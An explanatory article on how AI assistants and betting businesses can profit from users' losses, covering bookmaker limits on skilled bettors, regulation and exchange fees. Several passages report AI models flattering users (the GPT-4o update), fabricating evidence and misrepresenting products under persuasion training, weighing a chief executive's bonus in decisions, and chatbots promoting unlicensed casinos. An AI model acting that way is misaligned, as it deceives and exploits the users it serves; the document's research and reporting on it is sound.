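# What happens when an AI provider profits from its users' losses

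## How a provider's income can depend on its users' losses

Many companies now offer AI assistants that help people bet, trade, shop or pass the time. In some of these businesses, the provider (the company that supplies the assistant and decides how it behaves) earns more when its users do worse. Stockbrokers, estate agents and bookmakers have long had similar conflicts of interest, because they advise customers while holding a stake in what those customers do next. An AI assistant does the adviser's job with software that one company controls and a great many people may use, so even a slight bias in its advice can be worth a lot of money.

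Betting shows the conflict most plainly. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes two betting chatbots. AceAI, in the app of the American betting company FanDuel, helps customers build parlays (single bets that pay only if several things all happen). MonsterGPT gathers sports data and predicts winners for $77 a month. Suppose a bettor asks both about the same parlay, and both rightly advise against it because the odds are poor. If the bettor takes the advice, FanDuel loses the profit it expected from that bet. The company behind MonsterGPT keeps its $77 either way, and a customer who avoided a bad bet has some reason to renew.

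In this case, FanDuel is the bettor's counterparty, which means it takes the other side of the bet and gains what the customer loses. A bookmaker (Americans say sportsbook) sets the odds and is the counterparty to every bet, while an exchange matches customers with one another and charges them a fee. One company can do both, as FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, does. According to Flutter's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, sportsbook customers bet at odds that Flutter sets with a margin in its own favour. On its Betfair exchanges and on FanDuel Predicts, a prediction market that opened in December 2025, customers bet "against each other and not against the house", and Flutter takes a commission. Sportsbooks brought in 53% of Flutter's 2025 revenue, and online casino games, poker and lotteries brought in 44%. Everything else, including exchanges and prediction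 markets, made up only 3%.

### What counts as a loss

A user's loss is what they give up in money, time or wellbeing, minus the value they place on what they get in return. Ordinary spending therefore doesn't count as harm. Someone who spends $80 on bets in a month and gets $50 worth of enjoyment has lost $30. Someone who spends forty hours with a companion app and is glad of it may have lost nothing, while someone who gives up sleep and friends to do the same has lost a good deal, even if they paid nothing.

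Lost money is much easier to measure than lost time or wellbeing. People can also value something in the moment and regret it a month later, so any estimate of their total loss depends on when they are asked.

### Four sources of income, one test

Providers draw on four sources of income. They can take a share of what users lose, as a bookmaker does. They can charge a fee on volume or use, such as an exchange's commission or a price per request. Third parties can pay them, usually advertisers or sellers who want customers. And users can pay a subscription. Written as a sum:

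profit = cL + fV + A + S − K

L is users' losses, c is the provider's share of those losses, V is volume, f is the fee on that volume, A is third-party payments, S is subscriptions, and K is the cost of serving users. The formula is an accounting tool for comparing businesses. It is not a published economic model and can't be used on its own to predict anything.

Users also pay fees and subscriptions, but c covers only income that grows because the user did worse. A bookmaker collects the money a bettor loses, whether or not the bettor had fun. Comparisons over time still work as long as the enjoyment stays the same, because a change in L is then a change in money.

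Real providers combine these terms. According to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), OpenAI and Google have put advertising into their AI products, while Anthropic has not. OpenAI also sells subscriptions. For a company with both A and S, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes the central problem as using advertising money to fund the service while still giving users a reason to pay for a higher tier. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) adds the possibility of a free assistant funded by sales of something else, such as phones or deliveries. The margin on those sales then serves as f. K matters too, since a more capable model or longer reasoning uses more computing, although *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply.

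The test to put to any of these businesses is short: if better advice cuts L, does profit fall, stay level or rise?

Suppose a hypothetical user stakes 1,000 a month and loses 80 of it. That proportion is realistic, since Flutter's *Q4 and Fiscal Year 2025 Earnings* reports a net revenue margin of 8.9% for its US sportsbook in the last quarter of 2025. If better advice cuts the user's loss to 30, a bookmaker that keeps the whole loss (c = 1) earns 30 a month instead of 80. An exchange that charges 1% of volume earns 10 either way.

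The gap widens over a longer period. Say the user gives up betting after losing 800 in total. That takes ten months at 80 a month and nearly twenty-seven at 30 a month. The bookmaker collects 800 in both cases but waits longer for it in the second. The exchange collects 100 in the first case and about 267 in the second, so it earns about 167 more when the user gets good advice.

A counterparty can suffer when its customers lose too fast. On Flutter's *FLUT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management told investors that persistently high margins on American football had led to "lower levels of customer engagement", because customers who have lost their money have less left to bet. MarketBeat, a financial news site, reported from the same call that badly timed promotions had added to customer departures and a loss of market share. How much of the drop came from fast losses is uncertain, because the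 company was explaining a weak period to its shareholders and also blamed a dull end to the football season. The mechanism is still plausible, so the test has to cover a customer's whole stay, not just one month. This mechanism gives a bookmaker a reason to slow its customers' losses but not to end them. If L turns negative because a customer has learned to win, the bookmaker loses money, which is why many bookmakers limit winners.

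Fee income has its own weakness, because the exchange earns money only if the user bets, whichever bets they choose. If the best advice is to stake 400 a month instead of 1,000, following it cuts the exchange's fees from 10 to 4. The problem is more serious for a subscription to a betting chatbot, since a user who sensibly stops betting has no use for the chatbot. With third-party payments, better advice raises the provider's income when the paying seller has the better product and lowers it when the seller doesn't.

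### How an incentive reaches the assistant

The assistant owns no share of the profit. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) presents a related formal model, in which the AI's payoff may differ from the user's. That payoff depends on the conversation and the state of the world, but never directly on how things turn out for the user. An AI that earns its payoff by seeming helpful at the time may overplay the surprising features of one option. In one of the paper's examples, a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that supplies only accurate information. The model concerns the AI's objective, whereas the profit formula concerns the company's money. Four routes can connect the objective and the money.

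The most direct way for a provider to tilt a model's advice is a written instruction. The provider can place a system prompt, which users normally do not see, before every conversation and can change it within hours. The prompt need not order anything improper, because knowing who gains may be enough to influence the model. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models business decisions that affected a superior's bonus. In one trial, the model worked out in its written reasoning that cancelling a research programme would save $75,000, lift operating income past a $9.8 million target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus, before it considered the long-term cost. Models in these tests could openly cite the bonus as a business reason, with no sign that they saw it as an interest to set aside. The experiment does not establish what happens inside the model, and a chief executive's bonus is quite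 different from a bookmaker's margin, but the results suggest that a provider could tilt advice without explicitly telling the model to favour it.

Training is the second route. Developers score a model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. A stand-in for profit, such as sales or time spent, can serve as the score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models on the messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. With one training method, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57% from a very low base. Results also varied by model. Disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled for one model under the other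 training method, but fell for the other model under both methods.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Models were trained to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, while another model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was how far the juror's belief in a conviction had moved after three rounds. Against a juror who was hard to persuade, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also invented more evidence, going from about one false claim per game to more than six. This habit carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks the models had not been trained on.

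Wei and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish fabrication from honest tactics such as logical argument. Both went with larger shifts in belief, so training could settle on any tactic that worked and was easy to find. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for bad ones gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty. The juror and the judge that counted the fabrications were both models, so the exact figures may not carry over to human listeners. Still, a provider that trains on sales alone would be running a similar experiment on its customers.

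Product tests can make an assistant worse for its users without anyone intending it. A company shows two versions to different groups of users, keeps the one that scores better, and repeats the process. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. Within days it changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour and then withdrew the update.

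The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, puts more weight on commerce. It reports that the winning version was chosen because users came back more often, and that managers approved it despite a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its trials measure, but they differ on the motive. That difference matters because *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) locates the true conflict of interest in engagement measures tied to retention or revenue. It treats satisfaction ratings as an imperfect guide to users' interests, and reliance on them as chiefly a question of competence.

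The last route is to limit what the model can see or recommend. AceAI builds bet slips from FanDuel's own catalogue of bets, according to the racing newspaper Daily Racing Form. An assistant confined to one bookmaker's catalogue cannot send users to better odds elsewhere, even if all its answers are honest. Shahidi and colleagues compare assistants supplied by a platform to the shoes a bowling alley lends out. Such assistants are convenient and work well on the platform, but they may steer users towards the platform's interests or leave out what its rivals offer. A company whose assistant users bring from outside has less reason to do this, though the platform can restrict that assistant's access.

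### Having an incentive and acting on it

A company with a strong incentive to exploit its users may still choose not to, or may shield the staff and systems that deal with them from that incentive. FanDuel told members of Congress in its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) that the managers who look after its VIP customers earn salaries that depend neither on how much those customers bet nor on whether they win. It added that it wants players to enjoy the product "for months and years to come". Such a pay rule can be a real safeguard, but this is the company's own account, given in reply to critical questions, and the rule covers human staff, not AceAI. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's note *What does fair play look like* quotes a FanDuel executive who said that AceAI assembles parlays and also helps to detect warning signs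 of problem gambling.

A developer's good behaviour does not remove the incentive either. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that the conflict remains even after a developer corrects a model that flatters its users, because the developer still profits from engagement and still makes every later decision about the product.

Bad advice doesn't prove that an incentive caused it. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reports that general-purpose chatbots from Meta and Google promoted casinos without national licences when reporters prompted them. One Meta chatbot called casinos that skip identity checks the "Holy Grail!" Neither company takes the bets at those casinos, and poor safeguards could explain the answers as well as a commercial motive could.

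Stronger evidence would be the text of an instruction, the reward used in training, the trial result that decided a launch, or a change in behaviour when only the incentive changes. Outsiders seldom see any of these for a commercial assistant. Bookmakers' dealings with their customers are easier to check, because a bookmaker that wants less business from a particular bettor has to lower that person's maximum stake.

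## Bookmakers that limit skilled bettors

How often a customer must win before a bookmaker loses money to them depends on the odds. On a standard American football bet, the customer backs a team against a point spread, which means that the favourite has to win by more than a set number of points. The customer risks 110 to win 100. If w is the share of bets that the customer wins, the average result per bet is

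100w − 110(1 − w)

A bettor who stakes 110 to win 100 has to win 110/210, or 52.4%, of bets to break even. Someone who picks at random wins half and loses 5 per bet on average. That loss is the bookmaker's margin, which comes from the gap between fair odds and the odds it offers.

A stake factor is the share of the normal maximum bet that a bookmaker allows a particular customer. At a stake factor of 10%, someone who could otherwise bet 110 can bet only 11.

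| Share of bets won | Average result per bet, staking 110 | Average result at a stake factor of 10%, staking 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | −9.20 | −0.92 |
| 50% | −5.00 | −0.50 |
| 52.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | +5.50 | +0.55 |

The bettor who wins 55% of bets is as skilled as before but now costs the bookmaker 275 over 500 bets instead of 2,750. Bookmakers can also raise stake factors. If the bookmaker doubles the maximum stake for a customer who wins 48% of bets, and the customer bets the new maximum, the bookmaker's expected income per bet rises from 9.20 to 18.40.

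### Why bookmakers take positions

A bookmaker that balanced its book would have little reason to care which customers were skilled, because the losing customers would pay the winning ones. If two customers each staked 110 on opposite teams, the bookmaker would collect 220, pay the winner 210 and keep 10 whatever the result. Many people believe that bookmakers avoid the problem of skilled customers this way.

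The economist Steven Levitt tested this belief. In *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, Levitt (2004) argued that bookmakers announce a price, seldom change it much, and stand to win or lose large sums on the result. The working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002), describes three ways a bookmaker can make money under this system. It can guess in advance which price will split the money evenly. It can predict games better than its customers do, set accurate odds and collect its margin on average. Or it can predict both the games and its customers' tastes, and deliberately set prices slightly wrong.

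The algebra for the last strategy is short. Let p be the chance that the favourite beats the spread, f the share of money on the favourite, and v the commission on losing bets (0.10 at standard odds). For each 1 that bettors stand to win, the bookmaker expects

(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

If either p or f is one half, the bookmaker's expected profit is v/2, or 5 on a bet to win 100. If two-thirds of the money goes on favourites and the bookmaker sets the spread a little too high, so that favourites beat it only 48% of the time, its expected profit rises to 6.40. Customers who back favourites then lose 9.20 per bet on average, and those who back underdogs lose only 0.80. The bookmaker can't raise the spread much further, because if favourites beat it 47% of the time, anyone who always backs underdogs wins 53% of bets and makes a profit.

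Levitt's data came from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 American football season. The 285 entrants each paid $250 and picked five games a week. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Levitt estimated that the bookmaker's pricing made its gross profit margin 20 to 30% higher than balanced books would have. But the entrants were competing for prizes and every pick counted the same, so the contest could not show how a rich, skilled bettor would have bet real money.

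Later studies with better data agree that books are unbalanced. Paul and Weinbach's *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?* used the actual shares of dollars bet at one online bookmaker and found significantly more money on large favourites and on favourites playing away. Humphreys's *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games* ran simulations on real bet volumes from 2005 to 2008 and found that unbalanced betting was profitable, in some cases more so than balanced betting would have been. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (2003) used records that prosecutors in Brooklyn had seized, which showed that one large operation often won or lost $100,000 in a day on bets of about $500,000.

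It is less clear that bookmakers distort their prices on purpose. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) describes a German bookmaker that took about 80% of its money on bets that matches would have three or more goals, but offered the same average return on both sides. It therefore held a large position without charging more for the popular bet. Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* adds that DraftKings, one of the largest American bookmakers, now publishes how its customers' money is split across bets, which it would be unlikely to do if the figures helped people beat it. All of these bookmakers risk losing money when their prices are wrong, whether or not they also exploit their customers' tastes, so they all have a reason to care who is betting.

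### Adverse selection and the defences against it

Levitt found little sign of skilled bettors among the contest's entrants, but warned that even a few could be "financially disastrous" for a bookmaker. A bookmaker posts odds that anyone may accept, which exposes it to adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed customers to trade when the quoted price is wrong.

Suppose a bookmaker prices a game as even, and an injury then raises one team's chance of beating the spread to 60%. A bettor who hears the news first expects to gain 16 on a stake of 110. The other customers, if they divide evenly between the teams, still lose 5 on average on the same stake. If everyone stakes the same amount, the bookmaker breaks even when about 24% of its customers are informed. If informed customers bet ten times as much as the others, the break-even share falls to about 3%. A stake factor of 10% cuts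 their bets to the same size as everyone else's, which raises the break-even share back to about 24%.

The bookmaker could instead move its odds as soon as an informed customer bets. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record a discussion between the regulator, betting companies and their critics. In it, the chairman of Prime Sports, a small new bookmaker, said the company lets every customer bet the maximum for a given market and uses skilled customers' bets to correct its prices. However, moving the odds protects a bookmaker only from later bets, and somebody has to watch every market closely. The chairman argued that the big companies offer more markets than they can monitor in real time.

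A wider margin protects the bookmaker on every bet, but all customers pay for it. To stop a bettor who wins 55% of the time from making a profit, the bookmaker would have to require a stake of about 122 to win 100. A customer who picks at random would then lose an average of 9.1% of each stake, twice the present 4.5%.

Limits on individuals avoid that cost and let the bookmaker keep learning from the people it limits. FanDuel's representative told the commission that bets from limited customers still go through and give the company information about their patterns. A small bet shows which side a skilled customer favours, and the bookmaker stands to lose much less on it than on a full stake. Closing the account would avoid even that loss, but the bookmaker would no longer see the customer's bets.

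Bookmakers are especially exposed in live betting, where some bettors, known as courtsiders, watch a game in person and bet before the bookmaker's data feed catches up. One commissioner asked why companies don't stop taking bets during the delay. FanDuel's representative answered that the timing of the feeds is hard to calibrate. A bettors' advocate at the same meeting replied that a company that can't keep up with courtsiders shouldn't offer those markets.

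### What the Massachusetts regulator found

Complaints from limited customers led the Massachusetts Gaming Commission to ask bookmakers for account data in December 2024. The commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) contains both the request and the results. Bookmakers had to state how many customers they had registered and how many had the normal stake factor. For every customer whose factor was above or below normal, they had to give the factor, a report of closing line value, and whether the customer had a VIP host, an employee who looks after valued customers.

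Closing line value measures how much better a bettor's odds were than the final odds before the event. Someone who risks 110 to win 100 on a team has done well if the same bet later costs 125. The final odds reflect late news and other people's bets, so a customer who keeps beating them is probably skilled, even during a losing run. Profit is a much less reliable sign of skill. After 100 bets at standard odds, a person who picks at random has about a three in ten chance of being ahead, and a bettor with a true win rate of 55% has about a three in ten chance of being behind.

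The analysis covered every operator the commission asked for data. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lowered limits, and those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, while very few customers with lowered limits were. The memo doesn't include the strength of these relationships, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the bookmakers supplied the data in confidence.

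On average, bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts. Most of those limits were severe. Of the limited accounts, 12.7% could bet less than 1% of the normal maximum, and another 57.6% could bet between 1% and 24% of it. If the normal maximum was $1,000, a customer in the first group could bet less than $10.

In June 2025 the commission asked again for figures on the same accounts. Over the six months, most stake factors had not changed, even where closing line value had changed substantially. Bookmakers evidently don't keep adjusting each customer's limit to reflect recent results. One possible reason is that they rarely review limited accounts, since an account that can bet only a few dollars has little effect on their profits. Another is that they limit people for a pattern, such as betting on slow-moving prices, and see no reason to lift the limit after six months without it. The data don't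 show which explanation is right, but under either one, a customer who has lost their edge may stay limited.

These findings imply that a bookmaker's customer can gain only so much from good advice. A chatbot can save them money by helping them lose less, but if it teaches them to beat the closing line, the bookmaker becomes more likely to cut their stakes, whoever supplied the chatbot. The commission also asked bookmakers whether they use AI to set stake factors. A lawyer for the bookmaker BetMGM could not answer a similar question at the earlier 2024 meeting because nobody from its trading team was on the call.

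### British accounts, and why many restricted customers are losing

Rhodes (2025), chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* that some of the largest online bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%, in the previous calendar year. This rate isn't directly comparable with the Massachusetts figure of 0.64%. The British count covers active accounts and includes closures, whereas the Massachusetts request covered everyone registered since betting began there, and only restrictions made through stake factors.

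Of the restricted British accounts, 62.17% had a reduced stake factor and 51.69% had been closed, with many in both groups. Nearly 59% of the accounts with reduced stake factors were limited to less than a tenth of the normal maximum bet. One person may hold accounts with several companies, which helps explain why serious bettors meet restrictions much more often than the 4.31% account restriction rate would imply. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* describes a British racing newspaper's survey in which 31.8% of respondents said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts within a year.

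Over the lifetime of the account, 46.78% of restricted customers were in profit, compared with 25.42% of all active customers. If those percentages hold for the whole sample, bookmakers had restricted about 7.9% of the accounts in profit and 3.1% of those in loss. Accounts in profit were therefore about two and a half times as likely to be restricted, but bookmakers had not restricted about 92% of them. Most of these unrestricted customers had probably been lucky, and a bookmaker can expect to win their profits back.

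The figures also show that 51.29% of restricted customers were in loss. This can happen because bookmakers are trying to predict customers' future results, and past results are a poor guide to those. A skilled bettor can easily be behind after a hundred bets, as calculated earlier. Someone who lost for years before learning to win may still be behind over the life of the account.

Arbitrage also explains why bookmakers restrict some losing accounts. An arbitrage bettor backs opposite sides of one event with different bookmakers whose odds differ enough to guarantee a profit. Suppose one bookmaker returns 210 on a winning stake of 100 on one player in a tennis match, and another offers the same odds on the opponent. A bettor who stakes 100 with each will lose 100 at one and gain 110 at the other, for a certain profit of 10. Either bookmaker may restrict the bettor's account, including the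 one where the bettor lost.

Bookmakers restrict some customers by mistake. At the Massachusetts meeting in 2024, Fanatics admitted that it had made errors in its reviews. BetMGM said that a self-described casual bettor could be an "advantage player", its term for someone whose betting patterns suggest an edge. It also said it had resolved the cases of casual customers it had restricted by accident. Neither regulator has published an error rate.

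### Testing the bookmakers' case

Bookmakers say that limits protect against abuse, are an ordinary way to control risk, and give everybody else a better product. The claim about abuse has some substance. The bookmaker Caesars told the Massachusetts commission that computer programs, often attached to real customers' accounts, place bets very quickly. Groups of bettors also use other people's accounts to hide who is behind a bet.

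But abuse can't explain the whole pattern. The law firm Wiggin notes in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* that the British figures cover restrictions made for purely commercial reasons and exclude those for money laundering, safer gambling or prohibited activity. The raised limits in Massachusetts are even harder to explain as a defence against cheats, because letting customers with poor closing line value bet more doesn't stop fraud.

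Risk control fits the data much better, if the risk includes customers winning through skill. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, FanDuel's representative told Massachusetts commissioners that the company wants to "manage our liability exposure and avoid unsustainable losses" from certain bettors. Caesars said that it does not ban customers for winning and that a big win after a losing run would not worry it. This is consistent with the evidence, since lucky winners are still profitable customers, while skilled bettors are a liability even before they win.

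The claim about better products is the hardest to settle. BetMGM said that limiting a small minority lets it offer competitive odds to the rest, and FanDuel said flexible limits let it offer more markets and higher stakes to most people. The example of 122 to win 100 shows how this could work, since a bookmaker that had to take full stakes from skilled bettors would need some other protection. FanDuel also said bookmakers' revenue "plummeted" where Australia and Spain had restricted such limits, though the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) give no figures. In the same minutes, a consultant to the regulator predicted that companies forced to accept larger bets might make the product worse for casual customers, and he thought allowing exchanges would arguably be a better solution.

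But Levitt's model suggests how limits could make prices worse. Skilled bettors stop a bookmaker from distorting its odds too far, because they bet heavily on the side that has become too generous. A bookmaker that can cut those bettors' stakes has more freedom to overcharge everyone else. The German evidence casts doubt on whether all bookmakers use that freedom, but *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* gives some grounds for concern. Across 150,000 football bets with ordinary bookmakers, average losses were larger on bets that were less likely to win. For the same matches, the study found no such pattern in Asian handicap betting, a very competitive market whose customers pay close attention to price. Those customers differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of limits.

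Neither regulator has published how much limited customers would have staked, or how odds would change if bookmakers had to accept their bets. Without those figures, it is reasonable to believe that limits help large bookmakers offer casual customers a wide range of bets with high maximum stakes, but it is unproven that limits also improve those customers' odds.

### The rule on telling limited customers

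Britain lets bookmakers decide whether to limit customers. Rhodes wrote that being a successful bettor "is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law", but added that bookmakers should tell customers how, when and why they might restrict an account. He also wanted to know whether restrictions lead people to use illegal bookmakers or open accounts in other names. Wiggin predicted that the industry would resist any duty to disclose its reasons for restricting accounts.

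Massachusetts went further on disclosure with an amendment requiring bookmakers to have procedures for giving customers they limit "timely notice", with "a specific explanation" and the markets affected (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Revised Notice of Public Hearing*, 2026). The commission adopted it unanimously in February 2026. Edelstein (2026) reports in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* that commissioners agreed bookmakers would have to send the notice within 48 hours, and another after each further cut to a customer's limit. Customers whose limits predated the rule would receive one too. Bookmakers must keep the notices so that the regulator can audit them.

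Some companies had argued against giving much detail. DraftKings, for example, told the commission in 2024 that more detail would help customers evade its controls. That concern is fair for courtsiders and groups using borrowed accounts, but weaker for someone who has merely found good odds, because that person usually already knows what they did.

The first notices went out when the rule took effect on 1 June 2026. One DraftKings letter, quoted in Edelstein (2026), *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited*, cited activity "targeting perceived market inefficiency", or betting when the odds look wrong. Two of the company's letters contained the same typing error, which suggests they came from a template. Notices from Fanatics mentioned possible arbitrage. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* notes that customers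 learn the general category of behaviour but not necessarily which of their bets led to the company's conclusion.

The rule has been in force since that date, and the commission can tighten it if bookmakers' explanations prove too vague. The rule does not restrict whom a bookmaker may limit or by how much, as Dorson (2025) noted in *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited*. When the commission first backed the proposal in December 2025, its chair suggested collecting the account data again in 2026 to see whether having to explain limits had changed how bookmakers act.

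## Betting exchanges and prediction markets that charge fees

A bookmaker limits skilled bettors because it pays their winnings out of its own money. On an exchange, one customer's winnings come from another customer, so the operator can let skilled people bet as much as they like. The operator may still benefit from its customers' losses, because other customers may stop trading if there is nobody to win from.

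### How Betfair matches a bet

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) explains how a betting exchange works using a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025. Betfair showed two prices for an Italian win. A customer could back Italy at odds of 4.3, so that a £1 stake would return £4.30 if Italy won, or lay Italy (bet against it) at odds of 4.4.

Suppose Jim backs Italy to win at odds of 4.3. Someone must already have offered that bet, and in Whelan's example it is Alice. Betfair takes £1 from Jim and £3.30 from Alice and holds the £4.30 until the match ends. If Italy wins, Jim collects all of it and makes £3.30. If Italy draws or loses, Alice collects it and makes £1.

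Tom clicks to lay Italy at 4.4 and is matched with Mary, who had already asked for those odds. She puts in £1 and he puts in £3.40. Since Jim and Tom are not betting against each other, Betfair doesn't keep the difference between 4.3 and 4.4. It charges the winner of each bet a commission on their winnings, typically 2% in recent years. On Jim's bet with Alice, Jim pays 6.6p if Italy wins, and Alice pays 2p if it doesn't.

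Jim and Tom are takers, who accept an offer at once, while Alice and Mary are makers, who post an offer and wait. Takers get slightly worse odds in return for certainty that their bet will be placed. On this match, takers could expect to lose about 0.7% of their stakes before commission, compared with 4.5% on a bookmaker's standard American football bet.

### Who becomes a maker and who a taker

Whelan's model starts from disagreement. Customers hold different beliefs about Italy's chance of winning, and the average belief is correct. Each of them picks whatever looks most profitable. Let p be a customer's own estimate of Italy's chance, B the odds available now (4.3), L the better odds a maker could ask for (4.4), θ the chance that somebody accepts the maker's offer, and τ the commission. Backing Italy at once is the better choice when

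p(B − 1)(1 − τ) − (1 − p) > θ[p(L − 1)(1 − τ) − (1 − p)]

The left side is the expected profit from a certain bet at the lower odds. The right side is the expected profit from the higher odds, scaled down because the bet may never happen. Whelan estimates that the best offers on Betfair find a taker about 75% of the time. With that figure and a 2% commission, the model sorts customers in the Italy market like this:

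| Customer's estimate of Italy's chance | Most profitable choice, in the customer's view |
|---|---|
| Above 25.4% | Back Italy at 4.3 now (taker) |
| 23.1% to 25.4% | Ask to back Italy at 4.4 and wait (maker) |
| 22.9% to 23.1% | Don't bet |
| 20.9% to 22.9% | Offer to lay Italy at 4.3 and wait (maker) |
| Below 20.9% | Lay Italy at 4.4 now (taker) |

If Italy's true chance is about 23%, the takers are the people who are most wrong. An error of the same size loses them a larger share of their stake on outsiders than on favourites. A taker who accepts odds that need an 11% chance to break even, when the real chance is 10%, loses about 9% of the stake on average. A taker who needs 91% on a strong favourite, when the real chance is 90%, loses only about 1%.

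### Who loses on Betfair

Whelan tested the model on Betfair's records of more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024. The last odds before kick-off were unbiased forecasts of the results, which fits the model's assumption that the crowd is right on average. In 152,102 of the matches, he could tell makers from takers on every possible bet on a home win, an away win or a draw. After commission, takers lost 2.5% on average and makers gained 0.6%. Takers' losses grew steeply as their bets became less likely to win, while makers roughly broke even on most bets.

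The makers' small gain counts only offers that somebody accepted, so it doesn't show that making offers is a reliable way to profit. Whelan warns that other customers may be quickest to accept the offers a maker should not have made. Bookmakers face the same adverse selection, but a maker can't limit how much those customers bet.

The model still fits bets placed 15 minutes into a match, but it fails badly near the end. By 105 minutes after kick-off (roughly the 87th minute of play), takers lost about 70% of their stakes on the least likely outcomes. Makers who bet on outsiders lost almost as much, although the model predicts that these are their best bets. Takers who backed strong favourites in the second half made small profits, where the model predicts losses. People watching a match evidently overrate the chance of a late comeback, and Whelan suggests that excitement and hurried decisions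 cause this.

Betfair set none of these prices. It provided the market, and customers offered each other terrible bets.

### What a trade on Kalshi costs

Kalshi is an American prediction market, an exchange where customers trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi told its regulator in 2022 that it charged takers

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars, with the total rounded up to the next cent. The trade news site InGame reports the same formula for makers with 0.0175 in place of 0.07, a quarter of the taker's rate.

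For 100 contracts at 50 cents, Kalshi charges the taker $1.75 and the maker $0.44. The gambling newsletter How Gambling Works applies these fees to a coin toss. Instead of risking $50 to win $50, the taker risks $51.75 to win $48.25, an expected loss of $1.75, or about 3.4% of the money put in. A taker has to win 51.75% of such bets to break even, slightly less than the 52.4% needed at a bookmaker's standard odds. The maker also expects to lose about 0.9%, and Kalshi collects $2.19 whatever the result.

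These rates were still current in 2026. A fee comparison by InGame (2026) lists the taker's fee as 1.75 cents on a contract priced at 50 cents, and a table from the vendor River Markets lists the maker's fee as 0.44 cents. According to Kalshi's *Fees* page, some markets have their own rates, and only some charge makers at all. Makers paid nothing on parlays until August 2026, when Kalshi began charging them half the taker's rate, except on American football parlays whose parts are unrelated, according to *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026).

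River Markets describes long shots as much cheaper to trade than even-odds bets. That is true per contract but misleading for someone deciding how to spend $10, because $10 buys many more contracts when each is cheap.

| Price | Contracts for about $10 | Taker's fee | Fee as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 100 | $0.63 | 6.3% |
| 50 cents | 20 | $0.35 | 3.5% |
| 90 cents | 11 | $0.07 | 0.7% |

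Before fees, Kalshi's customers also did worst on long shots. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 prices from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025, a period in which only takers paid fees. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Across all prices, the average return was −31.46% for takers and −9.64% for makers.

Those averages overstate the loss on a typical dollar, because they give a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average, and the person who paid 95 cents for the other side gains about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, though one customer has only lost an average of 2 cents to the other. The gap between makers' and takers' returns is more informative, though part of it arises because takers bought more of the cheapest contracts.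 Makers who bought at 50 cents or above earned 2.6%.

Makers also overpaid for long shots. Whelan's model can't explain this if people are right on average, so Bürgi and his co-authors had to add a small tendency to overrate unlikely events. Kalshi has changed considerably since their data ended. It had begun offering sports contracts only in early 2025, and the bias towards long shots was already weaker that year.

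### Whether an exchange needs losers

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told the Axios Show that sportsbooks are "designed for customers to lose" and that this model "does not exist in prediction markets". The newsletter How Gambling Works quotes him and concedes much of his argument. Kalshi takes its fee whoever wins, and it doesn't throw out winning customers. The newsletter's author, whom the traditional sportsbooks have all thrown out, considers that a real advantage.

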